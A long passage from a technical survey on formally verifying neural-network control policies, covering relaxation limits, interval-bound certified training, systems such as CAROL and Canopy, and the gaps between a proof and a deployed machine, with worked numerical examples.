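Better slopes would not have tightened the bound of 3 on y, which comes from the upper sides of the two triangles. The triangle is the smallest convex set around a single ReLU's graph, so any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex set will get a bound of 3 or worse.

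Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) called this limit a convex relaxation barrier in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that many verifiers, including those based on linear bounds, approximate one linear program that contains the triangle for every unstable node. To measure how much precision an exact solution would add, they solved such programs for networks trained on images of digits and small photographs, using more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the errors that the verifiers could prove harmless and those that attacks could exploit, so faster or more accurate ways of solving the same relaxation would not have been enough to close it.

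Relaxing several neurons together can get past this limit. For the two ReLUs above, the following constraint always holds:

ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(x₄) ≤ x₁ + 1.

If both nodes are active, the left side is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₁ ≤ 1. If only one is active, the left side is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₂ lies between −1 and 1. If neither is active, the left side is 0. The constraint gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any branching. Applying it to each of the 20 copies replaces the 3.5 billion branches with a single pass.

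The constraint depends on how x₃ and x₄ are related. Each can reach 2, but not at the same time. An analysis that tracked only their separate ranges would have to allow for x₃ = x₄ = 2, so it could not derive the constraint. A multi-neuron method must therefore determine which combinations of inputs are possible before it can find useful constraints, and this takes more computation as the groups grow. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) keeps the computation manageable by relaxing small groups of ReLUs together.

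Even the best joint constraints for a whole layer have a limit, because the result is still convex. Take an input x in [−1, 1] and a first layer that computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The rest of the network computes

f = a + b − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a).

One of a and b is always 0, so f is always 0. But x = 1 gives (a, b) = (1, 0) and x = −1 gives (0, 1). Any convex set that contains these two points also contains (0.5, 0.5), where f = 1. An analysis that passes one convex set from the first layer to the second therefore cannot prove f < 1, however precise its rules are. It would need constraints that cover both layers together. Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem, because on each side either a or b is fixed at 0.

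Joint constraints and branching therefore complement each other. In the VNN-COMP 2025 results reported by Kaulen and colleagues, the winner relied on many linear bounds that take little computation, and it finished well ahead of the tools based on the more precise star sets, so a more precise domain did not guarantee a better verifier.

### Synthesising the abstract transformers

Researchers usually derive abstract transformers by hand, with a separate rule and soundness proof for each combination of operation and domain. Programs can now do part of this work by searching for the rules.

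The upper line for an unstable ReLU shows what such a search involves. The rule has the form y ≤ px + q, and the program has to find p and q for an input range [l, u] with l < 0 < u. Because the graph of the ReLU is convex, the line lies above it on the whole range exactly when it does so at both ends:

pl + q ≥ 0 and pu + q ≥ u.

These two inequalities are the soundness condition. To make the rule precise, the program minimises the area under the line, which is proportional to the sum of its heights at the two ends. At the minimum, both inequalities become equalities, so p = u/(u − l) and q = −lu/(u − l). The resulting line is the top side of the triangle that DeepPoly uses.

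For other operations, the condition can be much harder to reduce to a few inequalities. In *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers*, Kalita, Muduli and colleagues (2022) present Amurth, a tool that takes an operation, a domain and a small language for writing rules from the user. It searches for a sound rule that no other sound rule in the language strictly improves on. They compared its results with the hand-written rules in two existing program analysers and found that four of the hand-written rules were unsound.

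*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses a language model to propose the rules of an abstract interpreter for neural network verification. A numerical score of how badly a proposal violates soundness guides the next attempt. Each proposal must still pass a separate soundness check, because one unsound rule could invalidate every proof that uses it.

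## Training policies that a given domain can verify

The methods so far take the policy as given and refine the analysis. An engineer can instead keep a domain that needs little computation, usually boxes, and change the policy until that domain is precise enough to prove the property. VESPA did this indirectly by retraining policies from states where verification had failed. Other methods add the computed bounds to the training objective or restrict the policy to a form that the domain can analyse precisely.

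### A training loss from interval bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. The gradient of the loss (its derivative with respect to every weight) shows which way to move the weights, and software computes it by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. The interval rules consist of additions, multiplications and maxima, like the network, so software can differentiate the bounds in the same way.

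For a neuron y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the upper bound is

u′ = b + Σ (max(wᵢ, 0)·uᵢ + min(wᵢ, 0)·lᵢ).

If each input xᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the derivative of the upper bound on a neuron's weighted sum with respect to the weight wᵢ is uᵢ when wᵢ is positive and lᵢ when wᵢ is negative. The gradient continues to the previous layer through the same bound. At a ReLU, it passes through positive bounds and stops at negative ones.

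Take the plant x′ = x + u again, with the policy

u = −k ReLU(x) + k ReLU(−x),

where training sets the strength k. With k = 0.5 this is the halving loop. Let the property be that every start in [−1, 1] leads to a next state within 1.2 of 0. Interval arithmetic gives 1 + k as the upper bound on x′, and −1 − k as the lower bound, so the proof succeeds if k is at most 0.2. A loss that measures the shortfall is

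V(k) = max(0, k − 0.2).

Its derivative is 1 as long as the proof fails, so gradient descent lowers k.

Suppose the policy's task is to bring the state to 0 quickly, and the task loss is (1 − k)², the square of the next state from x = 1. Training then minimises (1 − k)² + μV(k), where μ is the weight on the proof. With μ = 1, the minimum is at k = 0.5, where the proof still fails. With μ = 1.6 or more, the minimum is at k = 0.2, where the proof succeeds, but the policy removes only 20% of the distance to 0 at each step, while k = 1 would remove all of it.

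The domain alone causes this loss of performance, because every k from 0 to 1 satisfies the property. Splitting the interval at 0, as before, keeps the computed next states in [−1, 1] for every such k, so the proof succeeds even with k = 1. A more precise analysis during training can therefore improve the policy as well as the proof.

For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, the usual loss replaces the score of the desired action with its lower bound and every other score with its upper bound. Researchers call training on such losses interval bound propagation (IBP). The bounds of an untrained network widen quickly from layer to layer, so training usually starts with very small boxes and enlarges them gradually.

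Only the final proof has to be sound, not the training loss, so an engineer can train with fast, rough bounds and then verify the finished policy with a more precise domain.

### CAROL: bounds on reward over several steps

Computing an interval loss for a policy acting over time requires the plant's equations, which are usually unavailable in reinforcement learning. CAROL, the system presented in Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri's *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates* (2023), learns a model of the plant alongside the policy. It repeatedly gathers experience, updates the model, and computes bounds for the current policy in the current model.

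The property concerns errors in observation. At every step, an adversary may shift each coordinate of what the policy observes by up to ε, but the true state does not change. If R(π) is the policy's expected total reward and R(π∘ν) its reward under adversary ν, the property is

R(π) − R(π∘ν) < Δ for every permitted ν.

To bound the worst case, CAROL runs an abstract rollout:

1. It samples one starting state and sets the total reward to 0.
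2. It enlarges the box of possible states by ε, which gives a box of possible observations.
3. It passes this box through the policy to get a box of actions.
4. It passes the actions and the original box of states through the learned model, and widens the result by an allowance ε_E for the model's error. This gives the next states and an interval for the reward.
5. It adds the reward to the total and returns to step 2, for T steps in all.

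The lower end of the total is the worst-case reward for that rollout. CAROL samples the random noise in the plant and the policy rather than taking its worst case, and averages the result over many rollouts. It can do this because it assumes that the noise does not depend on the state.

Yang and colleagues give a two-step example. The state starts at 1, the policy's action equals its observation, and the next state is s + a + e, where the noise e averages 0. Each step earns a reward of s + a, and observations may be wrong by up to 0.5. The first action is in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward is in [1.5, 2.5] and the next state is in [1.5, 2.5] + e. The second action is in [1, 3] + e, so the second reward is in [2.5, 5.5] + 2e. The expected total is therefore in [4, 8]. Without observation errors it is 6, so the errors lower it by at most 2, and the policy satisfies the property for any Δ above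 2.

These bounds are exact because every quantity grows with the observation errors and the same errors produce all the worst cases. They would not be exact for a policy that pushes the state back towards 0. If the action were minus the observation, interval arithmetic would put the total in [−2, 2], although its true range is [−1, 1]. The halving loop loses precision in the same way, and many control policies have to push the state back like this.

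The extra training loss is the difference between the reward of an ordinary rollout and the worst-case reward of the abstract rollout. In the general algorithm, the weight on this loss rises while the difference exceeds Δ and falls otherwise. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues instead set the weight by hand, between 0.1 and 1, and trained on single-step abstract rollouts.

Their main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward R under the worst adversary satisfies

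R ≥ R̂# − √(Var[R#] / (δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T)·C.

R̂# is the average worst-case reward over N abstract rollouts. The next term allows for the chance that these rollouts were unusually favourable. It equals one standard deviation of the rollouts' results when N = 20 and δ = 0.05, and it grows with higher confidence or fewer rollouts.

The last term allows for an inaccurate model. In each step, the model's error exceeds ε_E with probability at most δ_E, so the chance that this happens at least once in T steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ_E)^T. If δ_E is 0.01, this is about 18% over 20 steps. C limits how far the computed reward can be from the true one when the error exceeds ε_E. It depends on the largest possible model error and on how strongly the model, policy and reward respond to small changes, and it can grow exponentially with T.

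The published formula for C seems to give too small a value. It counts only the effect that an error in one state has on the next through the policy's action. In a plant such as x′ = x + u, the error also carries over directly, even if the policy ignores the state. A larger constant would fix this without changing the form of the theorem.

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained the policies with interval bounds and computed the final certificates with CROWN's linear bounds. CAROL achieved a better certified reward per step than MBPO, the learning method it builds on. It also achieved a consistently better certified reward per step than SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which train for robustness one step at a time, when all the policies were evaluated in the same separately trained models.

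However, the certificates allowed observation errors of only up to 1/255, about 0.004, whereas training used errors of 0.05 or 0.075. Even at these smaller errors, the bounds became poor at a horizon of 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, while a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. The experiments also set ε_E to zero, so the bounds hold for the learned models rather than for the simulator.

The next table gives average rewards measured over complete episodes, not certified bounds. It lists the rewards first without an attack and then under attacks of the size used in training.

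| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL had the highest average reward under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, though its lead on Ant was far smaller than the variation between episodes. Without an attack, its reward was about a quarter lower than MBPO's on HalfCheetah but 41% higher on Ant.

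### Canopy: certificates in the reward

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) applied interval bounds to internet congestion control in *C3*, a system they later renamed *Canopy*. The congestion window is a sender's limit on how much data may be in transit at once. If it is too small, capacity goes unused, and if it is too large, packets wait in long queues or get lost. Canopy builds on Orca, a controller in which TCP Cubic, a standard hand-written algorithm, computes a window and a neural network periodically multiplies it by a factor between 1/4 and 4.

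Yang and colleagues trained one version of Canopy for performance and another for robustness. The performance property is that the window must not grow after several observations of high queueing delay (0.75 to 1 on a normalised scale), and must not shrink after several observations of low delay (0 to 0.25). The robustness property is that a 5% error in the observed state changes the window by at most 1%.

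To check the performance property, the verifier puts a box around the permitted delays and keeps the network's other inputs at their observed values. Interval bounds then give a range for the change in the window. If the whole range is acceptable, the box is a certificate for that moment. Otherwise the verifier gives partial credit:

D = (length of the acceptable part of the range) / (length of the whole range).

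For example, if delay is low and the computed change is between −2 and 6, D = 6/8 = 0.75. D is 0 if no part of the range is acceptable. Training maximises a weighted sum of Orca's usual reward and this score. The learning algorithm treats the score as part of the reward, so the method doesn't need a gradient through the interval rules.

However, D can be misleading. A range from −2 to 18 scores 0.9, more than a range from −2 to 6 does, although both have the same worst case. Training could thus raise the score by widening the range instead of removing the violation. And if the whole range is unacceptable, D stays at 0 no matter how close the policy is to satisfying the property.

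Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on 18 artificial and four real records of changing network capacity. At each step, they cut the box of delays into 50 parts and checked each one. For high delays, they proved the property for all 50 parts at 50–66% of the steps, 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as for Orca. For low delays, they did so at 62–71% of the steps, 1.8 to 6.5 times as often. The version trained for robustness had a full proof at 44–70% of the steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. Training made proofs much more common but did not produce a controller that provably satisfies either property on all inputs.

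The version trained for performance also kept queues shorter. Its 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. On the real records with large buffers, it used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth than Orca. Random errors of up to 5% in the observed delay reduced Orca's bandwidth use by as much as 18%, but reduced that of the version trained for robustness by at most 2%.

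Orca's training curve shows why ordinary training is not enough. As the policy's reward rose, its score on the performance property fell, which left it further from a proof.

During training, Yang and colleagues cut each box into five parts. Without the cuts, the bounds were so loose that the trained controller's 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as high. With ten parts, the delay was 27% lower than with five, but the controller used less bandwidth. More parts also slow training. Orca completed 29.6 training rounds per second, while Canopy completed 17.7 with one part, 6.2 with five and 3.4 with ten.

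### Policies that are easy to analyse by design

Training with an interval loss keeps the network's structure fixed and adjusts its weights to make the property easier to prove. Another approach is to choose a structure that can be analysed with little or no loss of precision.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, divide the state space into a grid of boxes and give the network the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. Every state in a box gets the same action, so the verifier runs the network only once per box. For the plant x′ = x + u, a policy could use u = 0.5 on [−1, 0) and u = −0.5 on [0, 1]. Because the action doesn't vary within a box, the interval rules give the exact range of next states, between −0.5 and 0.5. But from most starting states the policy never settles at 0. For example, a state of 0.2 moves to −0.3 and then back to 0.2,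 so getting closer requires a finer grid.

The plant still causes some over-approximation, because the successors of a box rarely fill whole boxes. In an example by Jin and colleagues, a car's position is between 0 and 0.2 and its velocity is between 0 and 0.02. After one step, they are in [0.11, 0.39] and [0.015, 0.025]. These ranges overlap four grid boxes, so the abstract model has four transitions from the original box and includes states in those four boxes that the car can't reach. The model is finite, so an ordinary model checker can check it for safety or for properties such as "the car eventually reaches the goal".

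For a pendulum, this proved in two seconds that the angle stays within 90 degrees, after visiting about 1,100 boxes. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, it proved in 19 minutes that the car reaches the goal, after visiting 1.3 million boxes. The starting sets were tiny, though, and the car's starting positions spanned only 0.0001. For a cart-pole and a platoon of four cars, the search stopped after ten million boxes without finding a violation. The unexplored boxes might still contain one, so neither result is a proof.

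A coarser grid makes verification faster but can make the policy worse. Trainify (Jin et al., 2022) addresses this by first training a policy on a coarse grid. If verification fails, it uses the counterexample to choose which boxes to divide, as in CEGAR, and then trains again.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), replace the constant action in each box with a linear formula,

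a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ,

whose coefficients come from the network. After training, they extract the formulas and discard the network, so the verifier has only linear policies to analyse and loses no precision on the network. To see how much this reduces the grid, they increased the number of boxes until each kind of policy reached a required reward:

| Task | State variables | Boxes with constant actions | Boxes with linear formulas |
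|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 254 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 |

With one box, the final policy is a single linear formula, so training produced an ordinary linear controller for B1 and the quadrotor. The good results there may be better evidence about the tasks than about neural policies.

Tian and colleagues verified all 26 of their test cases. Polar and Verisig 2.0, two tools for conventional networks, verified 20 and 9 respectively. On the quadrotor, both reached a two-hour limit after two steps, while verifying the linear policy for 15 steps took 1,054 seconds. The tools analysed different policies, so the comparison reflects both training and verification. Tools for conventional networks have since improved, as CORA's 2026 quadrotor proof shows.

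A third option is to work out which policies are safe before training. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) starts from a known plant model and divides the state space and the space of linear control formulas into parts. For each pair of parts, it computes where the plant could go in one step and rules out pairs that could lead to an obstacle. During training, a projection adjusts the network's weights so that, in each part of the state space, the network uses only formulas from a safe part. The network is therefore safe however badly training goes, but whether it reaches the goal still depends on training and needs a separate check.

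REVEL (Anderson, Verma, Dillig and Chaudhuri, 2020) avoids verifying the network by pairing it with a simple symbolic policy that has a proven inductive invariant. At every step, the combined policy uses a worst-case model of the plant to check whether the network's action would keep the state inside the invariant. If it would, the combined policy takes that action, and otherwise it takes the symbolic policy's.

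For example, suppose the symbolic policy for the wall robot that holds each speed for two seconds is to stand still, with [0.5, 6] as the invariant. At 5 metres, the network's speed of 2 takes the robot to 1 metre, which is inside the invariant. At 3 metres, the same speed would take it through the wall, so the robot stands still instead. This keeps it safe but leaves it at 3 metres forever. REVEL therefore also trains a new symbolic policy to imitate the combined one, and verifies the new policy before using it. A policy such as setting the speed to 0.25(d − 1) keeps the robot inside the same interval and halves its distance from the 1-metre mark at every step.

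### What networks can be precise under intervals

Interval training can succeed only if some network both does the task and has tight interval bounds. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that such networks exist for single evaluations. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds, on every box in that set, are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f.

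In 2022, Zi Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to other activation functions, including the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent. They also showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient procedure can build these networks in general. The theorem therefore guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small or that gradient descent will find it.

In 2021, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points, there is a valid requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This result is consistent with the 2020 theorem, despite seeming to contradict it, because the requirement is chosen after the network is fixed, whereas in the 2020 theorem the network is chosen to suit a tolerance that is already set.

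A small calculation shows both theorems at work. Let the three points be −2, 0 and 2, and require the output to be positive within α of 0 and negative within α of the other two. The three intervals do not touch if α < 1. Consider the network

n(x) = 1 − (ReLU(x − θ) + ReLU(−x − θ)) / (1 − θ), with 0 < θ < 1.

Its output is positive exactly when x is between −1 and 1, so it meets the requirement for every α < 1. On the outer intervals, interval analysis proves this. On the middle one, if α is larger than θ, each ReLU has the range [0, α − θ], and the lower bound is

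1 − 2(α − θ)/(1 − θ).

This is positive only if α is less than (1 + θ)/2. The analysis allows both ReLUs to be large at once, which would require x to be near both ends of the interval. With θ = 0.9, the proof succeeds only for α below 0.95. Choosing θ = 0.98 raises this limit to 0.99. For any α below 1, the proof succeeds for some network, but no single network works for all such α.

The same is true of every other ReLU network. Suppose that the proofs for one network succeeded for every α < 1. The output would then be 0 at both −1 and 1, and the interval analysis would have to give a lower bound of 0 on [−1, 1] and upper bounds of 0 on the outer intervals. The bound on a weighted sum adds up the worst case of each term, so the sum can equal its bound only if every term is at its own worst case. Every node that feeds the output must therefore take the same value at −1 as at 1, and at least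 one of them must separate the middle interval from the outer ones as the output does. The same argument applies to that node, and so on back through the layers to the input x, which would also have to take the same value at −1 and 1, a contradiction.

The 2021 paper proves a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α < 1, there is a set of points with a valid classification that no such network, whatever its weights, can be proved to satisfy using interval analysis. The number of points in this set grows roughly as 1/α. Deeper networks can avoid this limit, so it doesn't contradict the 2020 theorem either.

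These theorems concern the range of a network's output, which is not enough to verify a closed loop. For x′ = x + u with x in [−1, 1], interval addition gives a result inside [−1, 1] only if the action's range is [0, 0]. Without splitting, interval analysis can therefore verify only the policy that always outputs zero on this interval, however precise the bounds on a policy's output are.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

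Training with intervals often produced networks with more provable robustness than training with tighter relaxations, even though tighter bounds measure the true worst case more closely and so should presumably make a better training loss. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues named this the paradox of certified training, and in a 2022 paper they traced it to two properties besides tightness: whether the bound changes continuously with the weights, and how sensitive it is to them.

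The halving loop shows the problem with continuity. Add the same small bias β inside both ReLUs:

x′ = x − 0.5 ReLU(x + β) + 0.5 ReLU(−x + β).

DeepPoly uses slope 0 for the lower bound on each ReLU if β is zero or negative, and slope 1 if it is positive. For x in [−1, 1], its upper bound on x′ is therefore 1 when β is slightly negative and about 0.5 when it is slightly positive. While β is negative, the derivative of the bound with respect to β is zero, so gradient descent on the bound leaves β unchanged even when a tiny increase would halve the bound. The interval bound is 1.5 + 0.5β, which is much looser but changes smoothly with β.

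Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds are as a function of the network's weights. In linear bounds, each slope depends on the numerical bounds of its neuron, which depend on all the earlier weights. Back-substitution multiplies these slopes across layers, so a small change in the weights can have a large and irregular effect on the result. Jovanović and colleagues also tried modifying the relaxations, but improving one property usually made another worse.

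One later response to the paradox, SABR (2023), computes interval bounds on a small box around an input found by an attack, rather than on the whole permitted region. Other methods, from 2024, mix an interval loss with the loss on such an input and tune the balance. The final proofs are sound even though these losses are not, because a precise verifier checks the network after training. Stefan Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation for the paradox in 2024 by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out the jumps. Tighter relaxations could then produce better networks than intervals, but required much more computation. The paradox therefore seems to come from optimisation, not from an inherent advantage of loose bounds.

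Image classifiers trained to be verifiable are still much less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR10, networks trained without regard to proofs exceed 95% accuracy. The best verifiable training methods of 2024 reached about 80%, with about 63% of test images proved robust to changes of 2/255 per pixel. For changes of 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell to little more than 50%, and about 35% of images were proved robust. CTBench, a benchmark study from the same year, retuned the older methods and found that much of the reported advantage of newer ones disappeared.

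## What a finished proof does and does not guarantee

A finished safety proof is a theorem about a list of weights, a plant equation, a starting set and an unsafe set. The engineer wants to know about a machine. The theorem carries over to the machine only if five premises hold:

1. The specification expresses what its author meant.
2. The plant model allows everything that the real system can do.
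3. The policy's observations stay within the assumed error bounds.
4. The deployed network's arithmetic gives results that the analysis covered.
5. The verifier made no mistake.

Further proofs can do much to establish the last two premises, which concern software. The first three concern people and the physical world, so they need other kinds of evidence.

### The specification

Manganaris and colleagues point out that wanting a system to behave "as desired" is ambiguous until someone writes the requirement in a formal language. Their own example shows how easily the writing can go wrong. A robot moves around an office building and must never enter the conference room while the room is busy. They write this as

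□ busy ⇒ ¬ in_room,

where □ is the "always" operator. By the usual convention, □ applies only to the expression right after it. The formula then means "if the room is busy at every moment from now on, the robot is not in it now". A robot can satisfy that and still walk into a meeting, provided the meeting ends some day. The intended formula has brackets: □(busy ⇒ ¬ in_room). The omission is probably a slip in typesetting, but a verifier would work on the formula as written.

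The robot must also visit the break room eventually. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the robot meets the requirement however late it arrives. Signal temporal logic extends the notation to continuous time and can express a deadline, such as "within 60 seconds".

A solver cannot detect such errors, because the mistaken formula is as precise as the intended one. One easy test is to try to verify a policy that everyone agrees is bad. If the policy passes, the specification is wrong or incomplete. A safety property alone may not be enough, since the 8-puzzle policies mentioned earlier are safe but never reach their goal.

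### Verdicts with more than two grades

Most specifications divide outputs only into acceptable and unacceptable, although some mistakes matter much more than others. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) lets the analyst arrange the outputs in a hierarchy of groups instead.

In their example, a robot reads road signs. For a range of slightly altered images, interval analysis gives a score in [1, 3] for "stop" and in [2, 4] for "yield". Either could be higher, so an ordinary verifier has to split the problem or answer "unknown". Suppose the score for "50 mph" never exceeds 1.5. The network then never chooses it, because the score for "yield" is always higher. If the hierarchy groups "stop" and "yield" as "critical safety signs", the verifier can report "abstract safe", meaning that for these images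 the network may confuse the two signs with each other but never mistakes either for a speed limit.

The procedure keeps every output that could have the highest score and looks for the smallest group that contains them all. The hierarchy therefore works as a second abstract domain, for decisions rather than states. The problem remains NP-hard, but the analysis may need fewer splits because it can stop once the remaining candidates belong to one tolerable group.

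The paper tests the idea on image classifiers and on simulated tasks in which a robot cooperates with a person. In the robot tasks, simple hierarchies made it possible to rank attacks on the policy by how many levels they violated. Some classifiers that failed the ordinary robustness test only confused classes within the same group, where mistakes are tolerable.

A graded verdict is a proof of a weaker property, and its value depends on the rest of the system. Confusing "stop" with "yield" is harmless only if the robot slows down and stops at both, which is the fallback Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli suggest. They also acknowledge that the groups reflect the analyst's judgement, so the analyst has another choice to get wrong.

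A verifier can also map the states in which a policy chooses an unsafe action, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reports that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this for a collision-avoidance policy called VCAS, while an approximate method, PREMAP, covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. Engineers can use such a map to decide where to retrain the policy or add a fallback.

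### The plant model

Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems have disturbances and change over time. A small difference between the assumed and real dynamics can invalidate a proof, even if the policy looks cautious.

The wall robot that holds each speed for half a second has the invariant [1, 6], which proves that it never touches the wall. Now let the floor slope slightly, so that the robot also rolls 1 centimetre towards the wall at every step:

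d′ = d − 0.5π(d) − 0.01.

At 1 metre or closer, the policy commands zero speed, so nothing counteracts the rolling. From 1 metre, the robot reaches the wall after 100 steps, or 50 seconds. A gentler slope only delays the collision. The original proof is still correct for a level floor. A proof for the sloping floor could cover a short horizon but not all time.

The halving loop tolerates much larger errors. If the plant adds an error w to each step, so that x′ = 0.5x + w, the interval [−1, 1] remains invariant for every w between −0.5 and 0.5. The zonotope analysis put the next state in [−0.75, 0.75] without the error, so it can prove the invariant only for w between −0.25 and 0.25. The loop tolerates these errors because each step pulls the state back towards 0, whereas the wall robot's policy never moves the robot away from the wall.

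An engineer can include a set of possible disturbances in the plant model, and the analysis adds this set at every step. The proof then depends on the set containing every real disturbance. Measurements can support this but cannot prove it, and the system may change afterward, for example as a motor wears out. CAROL's model-error term deals with the same problem by allowing for a small probability that the model is wrong.

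### Cameras and other sensors

A manufacturer may be able to state an error bound for a distance sensor. Cameras are harder, because the policy receives an image and nobody has an equation for every image that a road can produce. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, study a vehicle that keeps to its lane using a network that takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or about 393,000 numbers. Their closed loop is

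xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(s(xₜ, e)))).

The camera s turns the state x and environmental conditions e, such as the lighting, into an image. From the image, the network h estimates the vehicle's position and heading relative to the lane. The controller g then chooses a steering angle, and f gives the next state. Because s is partly unknown, Hsieh and colleagues replace s and h together with an abstraction M, which gives a set of possible estimates for each state and environment.

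Each set of estimates is centred using regression on simulated data, then made as large as safety allows. A program-analysis tool checks that the controller keeps the system safe for every estimate in these sets.

The wall robot shows how safety can determine such a set. Let z be a camera's estimate of the distance, and let the robot hold each speed for half a second on a level floor. It moves at most 1 metre per step, so any estimate is safe when the true distance d is more than 1 metre. Closer in, it stops short of the wall exactly when

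z < 1 + 2d.

At half a metre, for example, any camera estimate below 2 metres is acceptable. If every estimate meets these conditions, the robot never hits the wall, regardless of how the camera's network works internally.

The method derives what safety requires of the component, then measures how often the component complies, whereas the usual approach bounds the component first and then checks safety. Hsieh and colleagues do not try to prove that the real estimates always lie in M. They tested this with simulated roads and crop rows. The match exceeded 90% in some conditions, especially with finer abstractions and a narrower range of environments, but was poor in other parts of the state space. An estimate outside M does not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers that run. The simulator's images may also differ from those of a real camera.

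One group instead trained a generative model to imitate the camera and perception network. This gives a simpler network that maps the state and environment directly to an estimate, so a verifier can analyse the whole loop. The proof then depends on how accurately the simpler network imitates the original system.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Most verifiers analyse a network over the real numbers, but a deployed network usually computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. In single precision, whole numbers just above 2²⁴ are two apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Consider the sum

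1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴.

Evaluating from left to right gives 2, and no step needs rounding. If the processor starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately, rounding removes both and the result is 0.

Outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, ensures that an interval contains the exact real result. The interval also contains the deployed network's result if the network uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the analysis. If the order differs, the network's result can fall outside the interval. For example, the analysis may add a sum's terms from left to right without needing to round, giving [2, 2], while a network that adds them from right to left has to round and gets a value other than 2.

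*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this problem affects boxes and the usual implementations of zonotopes and linear bounds. The order of addition often varies in practice, because processors split long sums into parts in ways that depend on the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed together. Adding the numbers in decreasing order does not reliably give the lowest possible result, so a verifier cannot solve the problem by sorting them first.

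To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built image classifiers that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tried ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN. All ten missed the hidden behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest version that depended on the order of operations. The latter never activated in the eight environments tested, so its danger is still theoretical.

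In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown a related weakness by finding inputs that contradicted two verifiers' results because of rounding errors.

These networks were extreme by design, and a standard bound from numerical analysis suggests that ordinary ones are less vulnerable. If a processor adds n numbers and rounds each result to the nearest representable number, the error is at most

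(n − 1)·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

whatever the order. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴. For the sum above, this allows an error of about 6, which covers the result 0. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.006. Multiplications add further errors, but an analysis that allowed for both would cover every order, and a proof with a comfortable margin would survive. In half precision, where u is 2⁻¹¹, the same limit would be about 49, which is too large for most proofs.

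Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks. They expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations that the analysis can follow exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

### Proving the verifier's rules

A verifier can give a wrong answer because one of its abstract transformers is unsound or because its code has a bug. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) addresses unsound transformers with a tool called ProveSound. The user writes the transformers in a small language, ConstraintFlow, in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. ProveSound then uses a solver to check whether any values satisfy the constraints before an operation but violate them afterwards.

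For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the solver looks for an input range and an input within it at which the ReLU lies above the line. No such pair exists, so the rule is sound for every unstable ReLU in every network. One variant of DeepPoly uses a symbol for the slope of the lower line, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and ProveSound verified the rule for all these slopes at once.

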